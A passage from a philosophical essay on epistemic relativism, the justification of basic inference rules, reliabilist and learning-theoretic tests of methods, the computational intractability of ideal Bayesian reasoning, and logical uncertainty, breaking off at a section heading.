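If opposing rules can each support themselves, people who follow them may have no common ground. Richard Rorty made this point with the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine. Galileo relied on Observation when he believed what he saw through his telescope. Bellarmine relied on Revelation, the rule that permits belief in what the Bible reveals, and cited Solomon's words that the sun rises and sets. Bellarmine could defend his rule by quoting the Bible, and Galileo could defend his only by relying on his senses. Rorty concluded that no neutral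 standard of the time could show which man had the better rules.

Boghossian, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* recounts, states the resulting view, epistemic relativism, as three claims:

- **Non-absolutism.** There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies.
- **Relationism.** A claim that some evidence justifies a belief can be true only if it means that the evidence justifies the belief according to the epistemic system the speaker accepts.
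- **Pluralism.** There are many fundamentally different epistemic systems, and no facts make any of them more correct than the others.

Howard Sankey presents what he considers the best argument for relativism, though he rejects the view. According to this argument, any defence of a rule must appeal either to that rule, which is circular, or to another rule that needs its own defence. All rules are therefore equally unsupported, and a belief can be justified only by the rules of its own setting. Markus Seidel objects that the first half of this argument supports scepticism just as well. If no rule has any support, it is unclear how local rules could justify a belief even locally.

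The historical case is also more complicated than Rorty suggests. Kusch points out that Galileo accepted Revelation too. He and Bellarmine both thought that if someone demonstrated a truth about nature, the Church should read any conflicting passage of the Bible figuratively. They also agreed that the Bible decides questions that no demonstration could settle. They disagreed about claims that were demonstrable but not yet demonstrated. Galileo thought the Copernican theory was one of these and wanted the Church to suspend judgment, while Bellarmine insisted on the literal reading.

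Kusch thinks each man's views about nature, theology and evidence supported one another, so each had a coherent web of beliefs and rules, and neither could have rationally convinced the other. He does not conclude that they shared an epistemic system. He may be right about the two men, but one of them could still have had the better rules.

### What a relativist can tell people to believe

When Galileo said that his observations justified the Copernican theory, he was making a claim about what people ought to believe. A relativist has to replace it with the claim that the observations justify the theory according to the system Galileo accepts. Boghossian objects that Bellarmine could agree with this and still see no reason to change his mind. The relativist's claim describes Galileo's system but doesn't imply that anyone ought to believe the theory. Similarly, a person horrified by Genghis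 Khan can agree that massacres are permissible according to Genghis Khan's values.

Boghossian also thinks that pluralism undermines itself. Suppose one system includes the claim that a certain experience justifies a certain belief, and another includes the denial of that claim. If there are no absolute facts about justification, the first system is wrong and the second is right, so they are not equally correct.

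Gideon Rosen has tried to show how the relativized claim could still give people reasons for belief. He proposes that accepting an epistemic system means committing oneself to certain commands about what to believe, and that anyone who accepts a command has a reason to obey it. Galileo therefore has a reason to believe the Copernican theory if his system supports it. Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, replies that accepting a command to rid the world of fair-haired men would give nobody any reason to do so. A weaker principle, that people should either obey the commands they accept or give them up, is more plausible, but it would allow Galileo to give up the command instead of believing the theory.

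Ram Neta suggests that a system's principles could refer to the system itself, in the form "according to this very system, this evidence justifies this belief". Such a principle is automatically true and does not commit anyone to an absolute fact. But the principles of every rival system would be true in the same way, so a person would have no reason to accept one system over another.

Other relativists reject relationism. They hold that the claim "this evidence justifies this belief" can be true relative to one person's standards and false relative to another's, without any hidden mention of a system. The Encyclopedia credits MacFarlane with the most developed version of this view. Boghossian answers that two people whose claims are each true by their own standards do not really disagree, just as someone who says "it is hot" in New York does not disagree with someone who says "it is not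 hot" in Chicago.

MacFarlane also describes a more moderate relativism, the subjective Bayesian view, which seems the most defensible of these replies. Bellarmine presumably had a very high prior credence in the literal truth of the Bible, so he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did to give up an earth-centred universe. This view does tell each man what to believe.

Boghossian accepts that the moderate view is coherent, and compares it to etiquette. Slurping noodles can be rude in one country and polite in another because a single universal rule tells people to follow local custom. But someone who accepts conditionalization as an absolute rule can no longer argue that absolute rules are too mysterious to exist, so she needs another reason to think there are so few of them. There is such a reason in etiquette, where only local custom matters, but it is hard to believe the same of evidence,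 as Nora's hunches suggest.

### Entitlement without argument

Boghossian answers in *Fear of Knowledge* that people may rely on their basic rules by default and need an argument for them only if they meet a legitimate challenge. Such a challenge must come from a coherent system with different fundamental rules and an impressive record in the actual world. Vic's system has no such record. Boghossian thought Bellarmine's system could not qualify either, because a system in which Revelation was fundamental would conflict with its own rules of observation and induction. MacFarlane replies that only conflicting final verdicts make a system incoherent. He seems right, so Bellarmine's system may have been a legitimate challenge.

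Default entitlement also raises the question of which rules qualify for it. Harman says people may keep all the beliefs and methods they start with until these conflict. Boghossian replies, in his symposium with Williamson, that nobody can identify a conflict without already relying on some rules of logic. Harman's answer would also let Vic keep his views, because Vic thinks his failures are a good sign and so finds no conflict.

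Boghossian's proposal in *Blind Reasoning* is more selective. He calls an inference blind if the person making it cannot show that it is justified. Someone who was not disposed to reason by modus ponens would not understand the word "if", and so could not even consider whether the rule is valid. Nobody could therefore wait for an argument for the rule before using it, and Boghossian concludes that people cannot be at fault for using it without one.

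However, some concepts come with bad rules. Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules: from any *A*, infer "*A* tonk *B*", and from "*A* tonk *B*", infer *B*. Together they let anyone infer any statement from any other. Boghossian says that nobody could really follow these rules, so "tonk" expresses no concept. That answer does not work for an ethnic slur whose users must be willing to infer that all members of a nation are cruel, because people do think in such terms. Yet doing so does not entitle them to the inference.

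Boghossian once required that a concept's rules be valid, but later decided that this is not enough. His example is an invented concept, "flurg". To have the concept, a person must apply it to every equation of a certain type and infer that any flurg equation corresponds to a certain other mathematical object. These rules are valid because mathematicians have proved a very difficult theorem connecting the two, but inventing a word cannot entitle anyone to believe that theorem.

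His solution is to exclude defective concepts, which force people to accept a theory that they could have left open. The concept of a neutrino is not defective, because a person can have it while doubting that neutrinos exist, as long as she accepts that if anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. A person cannot have the concept "flurg" and doubt its theory in this way, although a more cautious version of the concept would allow it. "If" has no more cautious version, because a person would need "if" to state it, so the solution does not exclude modus ponens.

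*On the status and sources of the a priori* (2023) praises Boghossian for clearly stating the underlying problem, which is to explain why some valid inferences require a person to have beliefs about their validity and others don't. Concepts may explain the difference for logic. Boghossian leaves open how far his account extends beyond deduction, and it does not obviously help with Observation or Induction. Vic, for example, seems to understand every word other people use to describe the bus. Showing that people are blameless for using a rule also doesn't show that the rule leads to the truth.

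Schechter and David Enoch have defended another answer, that people are justified in using a basic rule because it is important to their thought. Induction could be such a rule, since people need it for almost any prediction. But a rule can be important to someone's thinking and still mislead her, which is a reason to look at how well rules perform.

### How many beliefs come out true

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman proposed testing whole sets of rules by their results. A set of rules is right if the mental processes it permits would produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs. If the required proportion were 90 per cent, rules that produced 950 true beliefs out of 1,000 would pass. Vic's rule, which has produced none out of 200, would fail even though it supports itself. Goldman's test also avoids Carroll's regress, because a person can be justified by good rules without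 knowing that they are good.

A set of rules could produce mostly true beliefs by permitting only trivial ones, so Goldman also values rules that answer many questions and answer them quickly. It is harder to decide in which circumstances to count the true beliefs, because the victim of Wedgwood's evil demon reasons as other people do but gets most things wrong. Goldman first proposed counting only the results in worlds that fit people's general beliefs about the actual world, but later abandoned this proposal.

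Reliable methods can also seem unjustified. Boghossian borrows an example from BonJour about Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that such a power is possible or that he has it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Boghossian thinks Norman is irresponsible to hold this belief, and many philosophers agree.

Even if Goldman is right about what makes rules good, people have to use their own rules to find out whether those rules pass his test. Kusch cites William Alston's argument that neither ordinary perception nor the experience of perceiving God has a non-circular proof of its reliability. Under Goldman's test, Galileo and Bellarmine therefore disagree about a definite question, but they have no neutral way to answer it.

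### Reaching the truth in every open possibility

Formal learning theory evaluates a method by whether it would reach the truth in every possibility that the reasoner's assumptions leave open, without determining which possibility is actual. A method decides a question in the limit if, in each one, it eventually settles on the right answer and never changes it again. As with OSCAR, there is no signal that the method has settled on its final answer.

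Suppose a biologist wants to know whether all ravens are black. She answers yes until she sees a raven of another colour, and no from then on. She is right from the start if all ravens are black, and otherwise changes her mind once, when she sees an exception. No method that reaches the truth in every case can guarantee fewer changes. Anyone using such a method must eventually answer yes if every raven they see is black, and the next raven could be white, which would force them to change their answer.

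Other methods do worse. Someone who starts with no and switches to yes after 100 black ravens may have to switch back if a non-black one turns up, for two changes in all. A follower of Vic's rule takes every black raven as evidence that the next won't be black, so she keeps answering no. If all ravens are black, she never reaches the truth. This failure counts against counter-induction without assuming that the future will resemble the past.

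*Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (Namachivayam, 2026) builds a theory of justification on this idea, as an alternative to Bayesianism. A person has inductive reason to believe a proposition if believing it now is part of a method that decides the question in the limit with as few changes of mind as possible. The method must also require no more changes of mind than she is willing to make.

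No method can settle some questions. Bob watches an account in which Alice has promised to keep a certain amount, and asks whether the balance will eventually stay at or above that amount. An adversary could keep the balance high until Bob's method outputs yes, then low until it outputs no, and so on forever, so the method never settles on the right answer. But if Bob asks whether the balance will eventually stay high after at most *k* dips, a method can reach the right answer after changing its answer at most 2*k* + 1 times (five times for two dips).

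These guarantees assume that the evidence is true and that any white raven will eventually be observed, which won't happen if the only one lives where nobody looks. The reasoner also has to decide which possibilities to leave open, and Galileo and Bellarmine might have chosen differently. The theory also doesn't determine how many observations are enough for Induction. If only withdrawn beliefs count as changes of mind, the biologist can suspend judgment for her first million ravens without it counting against her.

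### Keeping up with the best rival

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz judges a method by whether it predicts nearly as well as the best of its accessible rivals, whichever that turns out to be, and drops the demand that it reach the truth. He proposes meta-induction, which gives more weight to methods that have been more successful so far.

Suppose Mia wants to predict whether the bus will be late. She can consult Vic and Iris. Iris expects whatever has happened most often. Each morning Vic gives lateness a probability of 1 and Iris gives it 0. Mia's loss is the distance between her prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the bus is late and 0 if it is not.

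1. She starts by giving Vic and Iris equal weight, so her first prediction is 0.5.
2. After each wrong prediction, she cuts that person's weight by about 15 per cent.
3. Her next prediction is the weighted average of theirs.

If the bus is always on time, Mia's prediction falls to about 0.03 after 20 mornings. Over 200 mornings her total loss is about 4.4, compared with 0 for Iris and 200 for Vic.

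Computer scientists have proved a general theorem about such methods, and Schurz relies on results of this kind. With *m* rivals and *n* rounds, and with the penalty adjusted to those numbers, the average loss per round exceeds that of the best rival by at most

√(ln *m* / 2*n*).

For 10 rivals and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.034. The theorem holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary has chosen.

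Schurz defends induction in two stages. First, the theorem justifies meta-induction without assuming anything about nature. Second, ordinary induction has predicted better than its rivals, so meta-induction supports using it. The second stage argues from past success, but it is not rule-circular, because the theorem justifies the rule it uses, meta-induction. The defence presupposes logic and mathematics, so it could not replace Boghossian's defence of modus ponens.

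The theorem also requires a limited number of rivals whose predictions are available in time. If they all predict badly, meta-induction may do so too. Meta-induction also compares predictions, but people want to justify more than predictions. According to Kusch, Bellarmine agreed with Galileo that the Copernican theory fitted the observed movements of the heavens extremely well. He denied that this made it true, so comparing predictions would not have changed his mind.

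The guarantee also covers the whole run, so it gives little assurance about tomorrow's prediction. Suppose that after 200 mornings on time, the bus comes late on the next 200. Vic would then be right every morning and Iris wrong, but Iris would keep the better overall record until the last morning. Mia would therefore go on trusting Iris and would predict badly on most of those mornings. She would still meet the guarantee, because Vic and Iris would each have a total loss of 200 after 400 mornings, and hers would be only slightly higher.

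## What it costs to compute the ideal answer

Mia's method is cheap to use, since each morning she adjusts two weights and takes an average. Most of the ideal rules take far more work than that, and nobody could apply some of them at all. Three different obstacles can prevent a reasoner from finding the ideal answer:

- **No algorithm exists.** An algorithm is a procedure that always reaches the right answer in finitely many steps. Mathematicians have proved that some questions have none.
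- **Every known algorithm takes too long.** The steps are finite in number, but no actual reasoner could finish them.
- **The information is not available.** The reasoner cannot store the numbers that the calculation needs, or cannot get them in the first place.

A faster computer is no help where no algorithm exists, and unlimited computing power would not supply evidence that nobody has collected.

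### Questions without an algorithm

No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's predictions, and by Church's theorem none can always determine whether a conclusion follows from given premises in first-order logic. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) points out that standard models of rationality nevertheless assume an agent who can always determine this in finite time, which no computer of any size could do. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this. He suggests that philosophers had not distinguished a reasoner with a great deal of time and memory from one with abilities that no algorithm could provide.

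The distinction affects what "no limits on time" means in the definition of the ideal rules. A reasoner who could take any finite number of steps would still be unable to settle some questions of logic. She would need to complete an infinite search to follow the ideal rules in every case.

### Checking beliefs for consistency

Propositional logic is simpler because it deals only with whole sentences joined by words such as "and", "not" and "if". It does have an algorithm for checking consistency, the truth table. Ben believes that the party is on Friday, that the concert is on Friday, that he can go to both, and that if both are on Friday he cannot go to both. These four beliefs are built from three simple propositions, each either true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations to check. No combination makes all four beliefs true, so Ben's beliefs are inconsistent.

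With *n* simple propositions the table has 2^*n* lines. Cherniak calculates how far an absurdly fast machine could get:

1. The machine checks one line in the time that light takes to cross a proton. He takes a proton to be 10^−13 cm across, which gives about 3.3 × 10^−24 seconds per line, or 3 × 10^23 lines per second.
2. He takes the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about 6.3 × 10^17 seconds.
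3. The machine could therefore have checked just under 2 × 10^41 lines since the Big Bang.
4. A table for 138 logically independent propositions has 2^138 lines, or about 3.5 × 10^41, so the machine would not have finished it.

The arithmetic is right, although the article misprints the time per line as 2.9 × 10^−23 seconds. A table for 137 propositions would just have fitted in the time available. Cosmologists now estimate the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years, which lowers the limit to 136. These corrections make little difference because each new proposition doubles the table. Even a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more propositions.

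Cherniak uses the calculation to argue against a principle associated with Quine and Donald Davidson, that an interpreter must treat other people as perfectly consistent, apart from confusions they could correct. If people had to use truth tables to check consistency, they could not meet this standard for even a tiny part of what they believe. But truth tables are an inefficient method, and the calculation does not rule out a better one.

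### What NP-hardness means

A better method can make a computation far faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of checking whether two numbers have a common factor. A 60-digit binary number can be larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so trying every smaller number as a divisor, at one per second, could take longer than the universe has existed. Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, needs fewer than 100 divisions for two numbers that size.

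Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of size 138, *n*³ is about 2.6 million, while 2^*n* is about 3.5 × 10^41, the figure for Cherniak's table.

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, someone can prove that a set of beliefs is consistent by giving one line of the truth table, and anyone can quickly check that the line makes all the beliefs true. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

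Checking consistency in propositional logic is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem despite decades of searching, and most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that none exists. Every known algorithm for checking propositional consistency takes too long on some inputs, whereas Church's theorem rules out any algorithm at all for first-order logic.

The result also applies to credences. A coherent person is certain of every tautology, and a sentence is a tautology exactly when its negation is inconsistent. A fast way to recognise all tautologies would therefore be a fast way to check consistency.

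### Coherence with everything one believes

In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, Pollock objected to coherence theories on the grounds that no reasoner could check a belief against everything else she believes. Cherniak's very rough estimate of what an adult mind contains gives an idea of the scale of that task. He estimates 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 items of general knowledge, two million memories of particular events and 100,000 goals. That is 2.3 million items before he adds any perceptual or motor skills.

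Comparing one new belief with 2.3 million others, at one comparison per second, would take almost four weeks. It would also miss many inconsistencies, because it only checks beliefs in pairs. Ben's four beliefs, for example, are inconsistent even though any three of them could be true together.

Pollock allows that warranted beliefs might be coherent in this way, but he adds that a theory of warrant also needs an account of the rules of reasoning. What a person would believe after all possible reasoning depends on the rules she uses, and those rules must work with a few beliefs at a time. If her final beliefs are coherent, their coherence results from applying those rules step by step.

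### A billion credences

The most direct way to store a coherent set of credences is a table called a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of answers to the questions a person has considered. For 30 yes-or-no questions there are 2^30 combinations. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and the table needs

2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers.

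A computer can store a table of a billion numbers, but each further question doubles the table, and 60 questions would need about 10^18 numbers. Cherniak's estimates suggest a limit for brains. He assumes that the cortex has 5 × 10^13 connections between cells, that each stores one bit, and that a fifth of them are available for knowledge, which gives 10^13 bits. A table for 44 questions would not fit, even if each probability took only one bit.

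The table would also be slow to use. A person with 30 questions would have to add up half the entries, more than 500 million numbers, to find her credence in a single proposition.

### Bayesian networks

Most of this table is unnecessary if many of the questions have no direct bearing on each other. A Bayesian network has a node for each question, with arrows leading to it from the questions its answer directly depends on, which are called its parents. Each node needs only a small table of its probability for every combination of its parents' answers. With 30 questions and no more than three parents each, the network needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers.

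Suppose Anna looks at ten cups on the shelf. There are 21 questions: whether the lamps are red, whether each cup is red, and whether each cup looks red. The full table needs 2,097,151 numbers. The network needs only 51, because how a cup looks depends directly only on its own colour and the lamps. That is one number for the lamps, one for each cup's colour and four for each cup's appearance.

The network also shows how apparently separate pieces of evidence interact. As before, Anna thinks that half the cups are red and has a credence of 0.1 in red lamps. When a single cup looks red, her credence that it is red should rise to 0.91. If all ten look red, one explanation is that all ten happen to be red, which has a probability of only 1/1,024. Red lamps would explain it much better:

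- Her credence that the lamps are red should rise from 0.1 to about 0.99.
- Her credence that the first cup is red should therefore be only about 0.504.

The other nine cups have no influence on the first, but they have removed almost all the support its appearance gave. A reasoner who considered each cup separately would miss this. The calculation is easy here because once the colour of the lamps is settled, each cup is a separate problem.

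In a network with many interlocking connections, the calculation may not divide up like this. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, because a network can represent any set of beliefs in propositional logic. Each simple proposition gets a node with a probability of 1/2. Other nodes represent "and", "not" and "if", and their parents' values fully determine theirs. A final node represents the claim that all the beliefs are true, and its probability is above 0 exactly when the beliefs are consistent. An algorithm that could quickly calculate this probability for every network could therefore quickly check whether any set of beliefs is consistent.

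### Whether approximation helps

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the ideal answer is also NP-hard, so settling for an approximate answer, as people seem to do, does not by itself remove the difficulty. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists both results and concludes that the only way to remove it is to simplify the problem.

It may seem surprising that a rough answer is as hard to get as an exact one. Imagine a fast algorithm that could find any conditional probability in any network to within 0.49. It would be almost useless for forecasting, but it could still check consistency:

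1. Build the network for a set of beliefs, as in Cooper's argument. Ask how probable the first simple proposition is, given that all the beliefs are true.
2. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability cannot be 0, so if the beliefs are consistent, they can all be true with this proposition true. Mark it as true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability cannot be 1, so mark the proposition as false.
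3. Keep that answer fixed and do the same for each remaining proposition.
4. Check whether the resulting line of the truth table makes all the beliefs true. If it does not, they are inconsistent.

With 138 propositions, 138 crude estimates would replace all the lines of Cherniak's table.

*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, applies results of this kind to Bayesian models of the mind. Cognitive scientists who use these models often accept that exact calculation is too hard for a brain, but say that the brain approximates it. The paper uses the example of finding the most probable explanation, as when a doctor wants to know which combination of possible diseases is most probable given the symptoms. Finding that combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. It is even NP-hard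 to find a combination whose probability reaches any fixed level above 0, however low.

Kwisthout and his co-authors claim that an approximate method is not necessarily fast, though they do not deny that brains use rough methods. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, goes further and considers it mistaken to view the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense of "approximation". It seems that an approximation should come with some assurance about the size of the error, since otherwise any guess would count as one.

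Sampling is an approximate method that can work well in one case and fail in another. A program could simulate many shops, choosing the lamps and cups at random with the right probabilities. It would discard every shop that did not match what Anna saw and count how often the first cup was red in the rest. When all ten cups look red, about one simulated shop in ten matches, so a few thousand simulations would be plenty. But with 30 independent pieces of evidence, each with a probability of 1/2, only about one simulation in a billion would match. More sophisticated methods move from one matching case to a similar one, but they can take a very long time to get from one group of likely cases to the next.

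Some probability distributions are quick to sample from even though, on standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can calculate their probabilities, according to Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. A reasoner with such a model could imagine typical possibilities in the right proportions without being able to calculate exactly how probable each one is.

### Restrictions that make inference tractable

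Kwisthout and his co-authors recommend restricting the problems a model covers and then proving that those problems are tractable. Their main example is a limit on treewidth, which measures how far a network is from having the branching shape of a tree. A network with low treewidth divides into small groups of questions that overlap only slightly. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group, but only in proportion to the number of groups.

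The questions about Anna's shop divide into ten groups of three: the lamps, one cup's colour and that cup's appearance. Each group has eight possible combinations of answers, so a program can work through 80 combinations instead of about two million. The structure of the shop makes this reduction possible, and the answer is still exact.

Shimony (1994) shows in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that finding the most probable explanation stays NP-hard under various restrictions on the shape of the network. It is also uncertain how much of what a person knows has low treewidth. Low treewidth is plausible for knowledge about a shelf of cups or a familiar illness, but less so for everything the person knows taken together, since Cherniak expects the mind's program to be huge and holistically structured.

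### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the most steps an algorithm takes on any input of a given size, so a few very difficult inputs are enough to make a problem count as hard. Programs called SAT solvers regularly check the consistency of circuit designs with many thousands of simple propositions, far beyond Cherniak's limit, by exploiting patterns in the designs. Everyday beliefs may have similar patterns. If 138 propositions fell into two unrelated groups of 69, their two truth tables would have only 2^70 lines in total, and Cherniak's machine would finish them in about four thousandths of a second.

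The results also describe how work grows with the size of the problem, which may not matter for small problems. An exponential method is practical for ten questions, and a method that needs *n*^10 steps is impractical for a thousand even though it counts as tractable.

Kwisthout and his co-authors accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but they attribute this to inputs for which the problem was tractable anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to have a fast method for Bayesian inference in general, but it does not show that the problems people face are hard. A psychologist could reasonably believe that most of those problems are easy before anyone has proved why.

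The objection from typical cases is a weaker defence of the ideal rules, because coherence requires the right credence in every case, including rare and difficult ones. Some difficult problems are also common, because people create them deliberately. Widely used codes, for example, depend on the difficulty of factorising very large numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone could write down certain numbers of about 400 digits that probably nobody could factorise with any available computer. A reasoner who reads such a number already has all the evidence needed to work out its factors and lacks only the computation.

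### Missing information

Even a reasoner who could do any calculation might lack the numbers to start from. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) studies what a Bayesian should do when she can't take in all the existing information. It covers limits on computation, information and communication, and the problem that people who have the information may have reasons to misreport it.

Neyman uses medical tests to show how information can be missing. Raising Ben's credence to about 50 per cent after his second positive result assumed that the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests react to the same harmless substance, they may always err together, in which case the second result adds nothing and his credence should stay at 9.2 per cent. To know what to believe after five tests, he would in general need 63 numbers describing how the disease and the test results are related,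 or 11 if the errors were independent. A doctor may know how often each test is wrong but not how often they are wrong together, because nobody has studied it.

Weather forecasting is limited by both computing power and observations. According to Neyman, forecasters traditionally solve equations on some of the world's fastest computers, yet beyond ten days their forecasts do worse than historical averages. More computing power would help, but the United States had only about 1,000 automated surface stations and fewer than 200 Doppler radar towers, and their instruments are not perfectly accurate.

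The same difficulty arises when people combine opinions. Suppose Anna starts with a credence of 50 per cent in rain, and two equally good forecasters each tell her the chance is 70 per cent. If they used the same data, her credence should be 70 per cent. If they also started from 50 per cent but used independent data, she should count both sets of evidence, which raises her credence to about 84 per cent. Averaging their forecasts gives 70 per cent in both cases, so it can be right only when the evidence overlaps completely.

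One approach Neyman develops is to choose the method that does best in the worst case over a range of assumptions about what the experts know. This is sensible for someone who cannot find out how much the experts' evidence overlaps, but she has to decide which assumptions to include, so, as with priors, part of the answer comes from judgments she makes before calculating.

Anna might also find that an expert has a reason to exaggerate. If she pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability he gave to what happens, and he thinks rain has a probability of 0.7, he expects 0.58 of the full payment for reporting honestly and 0.7 for claiming to be certain of rain. A payment based on the squared error, like the Brier score, removes this incentive.

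### Agreement without shared evidence

Two people could avoid guessing about each other's evidence by sharing all of it, but that may take too much communication. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their credences are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, both know that they both know them, and so on. According to Neyman, Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two people with the same prior can soon nearly agree without sharing all their evidence, by taking turns to report their credences and updating each time on what the other has just said.

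This saves communication, but the updating may require too much computation. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Suppose Anna and Ben each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. Each has a credence of 1/2 that the coins match, whatever they have seen. When they report these credences, they agree at once and learn nothing, although telling each other their results would have settled the question.

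## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

Anna and Ben each lacked evidence about the other's coin, but people can be uncertain even when they have all the evidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer with one output wire. A person might not know what it will output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see. Or she might know that it reports whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, but not have worked out the digit. She would have to look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but calculation alone could resolve the second. This second kind is called logical uncertainty, and the probability axioms don't allow it.

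### Two routes to logical omniscience

Suppose that *A* entails *B*. The axioms then require a person to be at least as confident of *B* as of *A*:

1. *A* and "not *B*" are incompatible, so *p*(*A* or not *B*) = *p*(*A*) + *p*(not *B*).
2. No credence is above 1, so *p*(*A*) + *p*(not *B*) ≤ 1.
3. "*B* or not *B*" is a tautology, so *p*(not *B*) = 1 − *p*(*B*).
4. Therefore *p*(*A*) ≤ *p*(*B*).

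The probability axioms apply even to entailments that nobody has noticed. For example, the basic principles of arithmetic entail every digit of pi, so anyone who is certain of those principles must have a credence of 1 that the 87,653rd digit is a 7 if it is, and 0 if it isn't. A coherent person must therefore be logically omniscient, which means being certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what she is certain of.

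Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962, leads to the same result without using credences. It represents what a person knows by a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be for all she knows. She knows a proposition if it is true in all of them. If *A* entails *B*, then *B* is true in every possible world where *A* is true, so anyone who knows *A* also knows *B*. For example, the principles of arithmetic entail that the 37-digit number 33! − 1 (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 33, minus 1) is prime, so by this account anyone who knows those principles knows that it is prime.

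Even without possible worlds, the usual axioms imply that a person knows everything entailed by what she knows. Under one rule, she knows every theorem. Under another, if she knows *A* and knows that if *A* then *B*, she knows *B*. When she knows *A* and *A* entails *B*, "if *A* then *B*" is a theorem, so she knows it by the first rule and knows *B* by the second.

### Why one tenth is still a sensible credence

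Anna has not worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of the digits computed so far, and she knows of nothing special about the 87,653rd. A credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 seems right. If she instead gave 7 a credence of 0 for each of 1,000 such digits, she would refuse to pay even a cent for bets that paid $1 for each 7, which would together bring her about $100.

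The arguments for coherence are weaker here than they were for rain. According to the accuracy argument, some coherent set of credences is more accurate than Anna's whatever the facts are. That set gives a credence of 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine, but she cannot find it without doing the calculation. Credences of 0.1 in each of the ten digits have an inaccuracy of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9. If she picked a digit at random and became certain of it, her inaccuracy would be 0 if she was right and 2 if she was wrong, or 1.8 on average.

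The Dutch book argument is open to a similar objection, which Garrabrant and colleagues credit to Ellery Eells. A bookmaker who knows a logical fact that Anna doesn't can take money from her for certain. If he has looked up the digit and it is a 7, he buys a bet from her for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. If it is another digit, he sells her that bet instead. But he could do the same with a coin toss that he had seen and she had not. In both cases her loss shows that he has information she lacks, and nobody would call her irrational for losing on the coin.

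The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. He later used the name "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that a person makes in limited time and can change by thinking further. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), such estimates cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability. Anna still needs some rules, because a credence of 0.7 in each of the ten digits would also be incoherent, and plainly unreasonable.

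### Counting only the implications a person has seen

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic theory of personal probability, in which what is possible for a person depends on what she knows. Anna must be at least as confident of *B* as of *A* only once she has seen that *A* implies *B*. Until she has calculated the digit, she may have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7.

This gives up most of the guidance coherence was supposed to provide. Before Anna sees the implication, a credence of 0.99 is as acceptable as 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't explain how to assign probabilities while an implication is suspected but unproved, which is when a person needs them most. Conditionalizing on observations also can't describe how Anna's credence changes after the proof, since she has observed nothing new about the world, so she needs another rule for learning by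 thinking.

### Entailment as something to learn

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal supplies one. He was responding to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right value, physicists counted this strongly in its favour. But if they were already certain of the motion *E*, then *p*(*H* | *E*) = *p*(*H*), so *E* could not raise their credence in the theory *H*.

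Garber's answer is that the physicists learned a logical fact, that *H* entails *E*. He adds "*H* entails *E*" to the language as a simple proposition of its own, with a credence that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A person can then conditionalize on it. Suppose a physicist starts with a credence of 0.2 in the theory. She thinks that if it is true, there is a probability of 0.8 that it yields the observed motion, because a true theory of gravity should get orbits right. If it is false, she thinks the probability is only 0.1. After she checks the derivation, her credence in the theory should be

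0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67 per cent.

This account is partly right about the episode, but Garber's reasoner is still omniscient about propositional logic, so she must recognise every tautology, however long. He also uses only one condition to tie the new propositions to their meaning: if *H* is true and *H* entails *E*, then *E* is true. This condition is too weak, because it allows a person to be certain that *A* entails *B* and that *B* entails *C*, but doubt that *A* entails *C*. Adding more conditions would fix this, but each one would bring back some of the omniscience that Garber wanted to avoid.

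### A limited set of sentences

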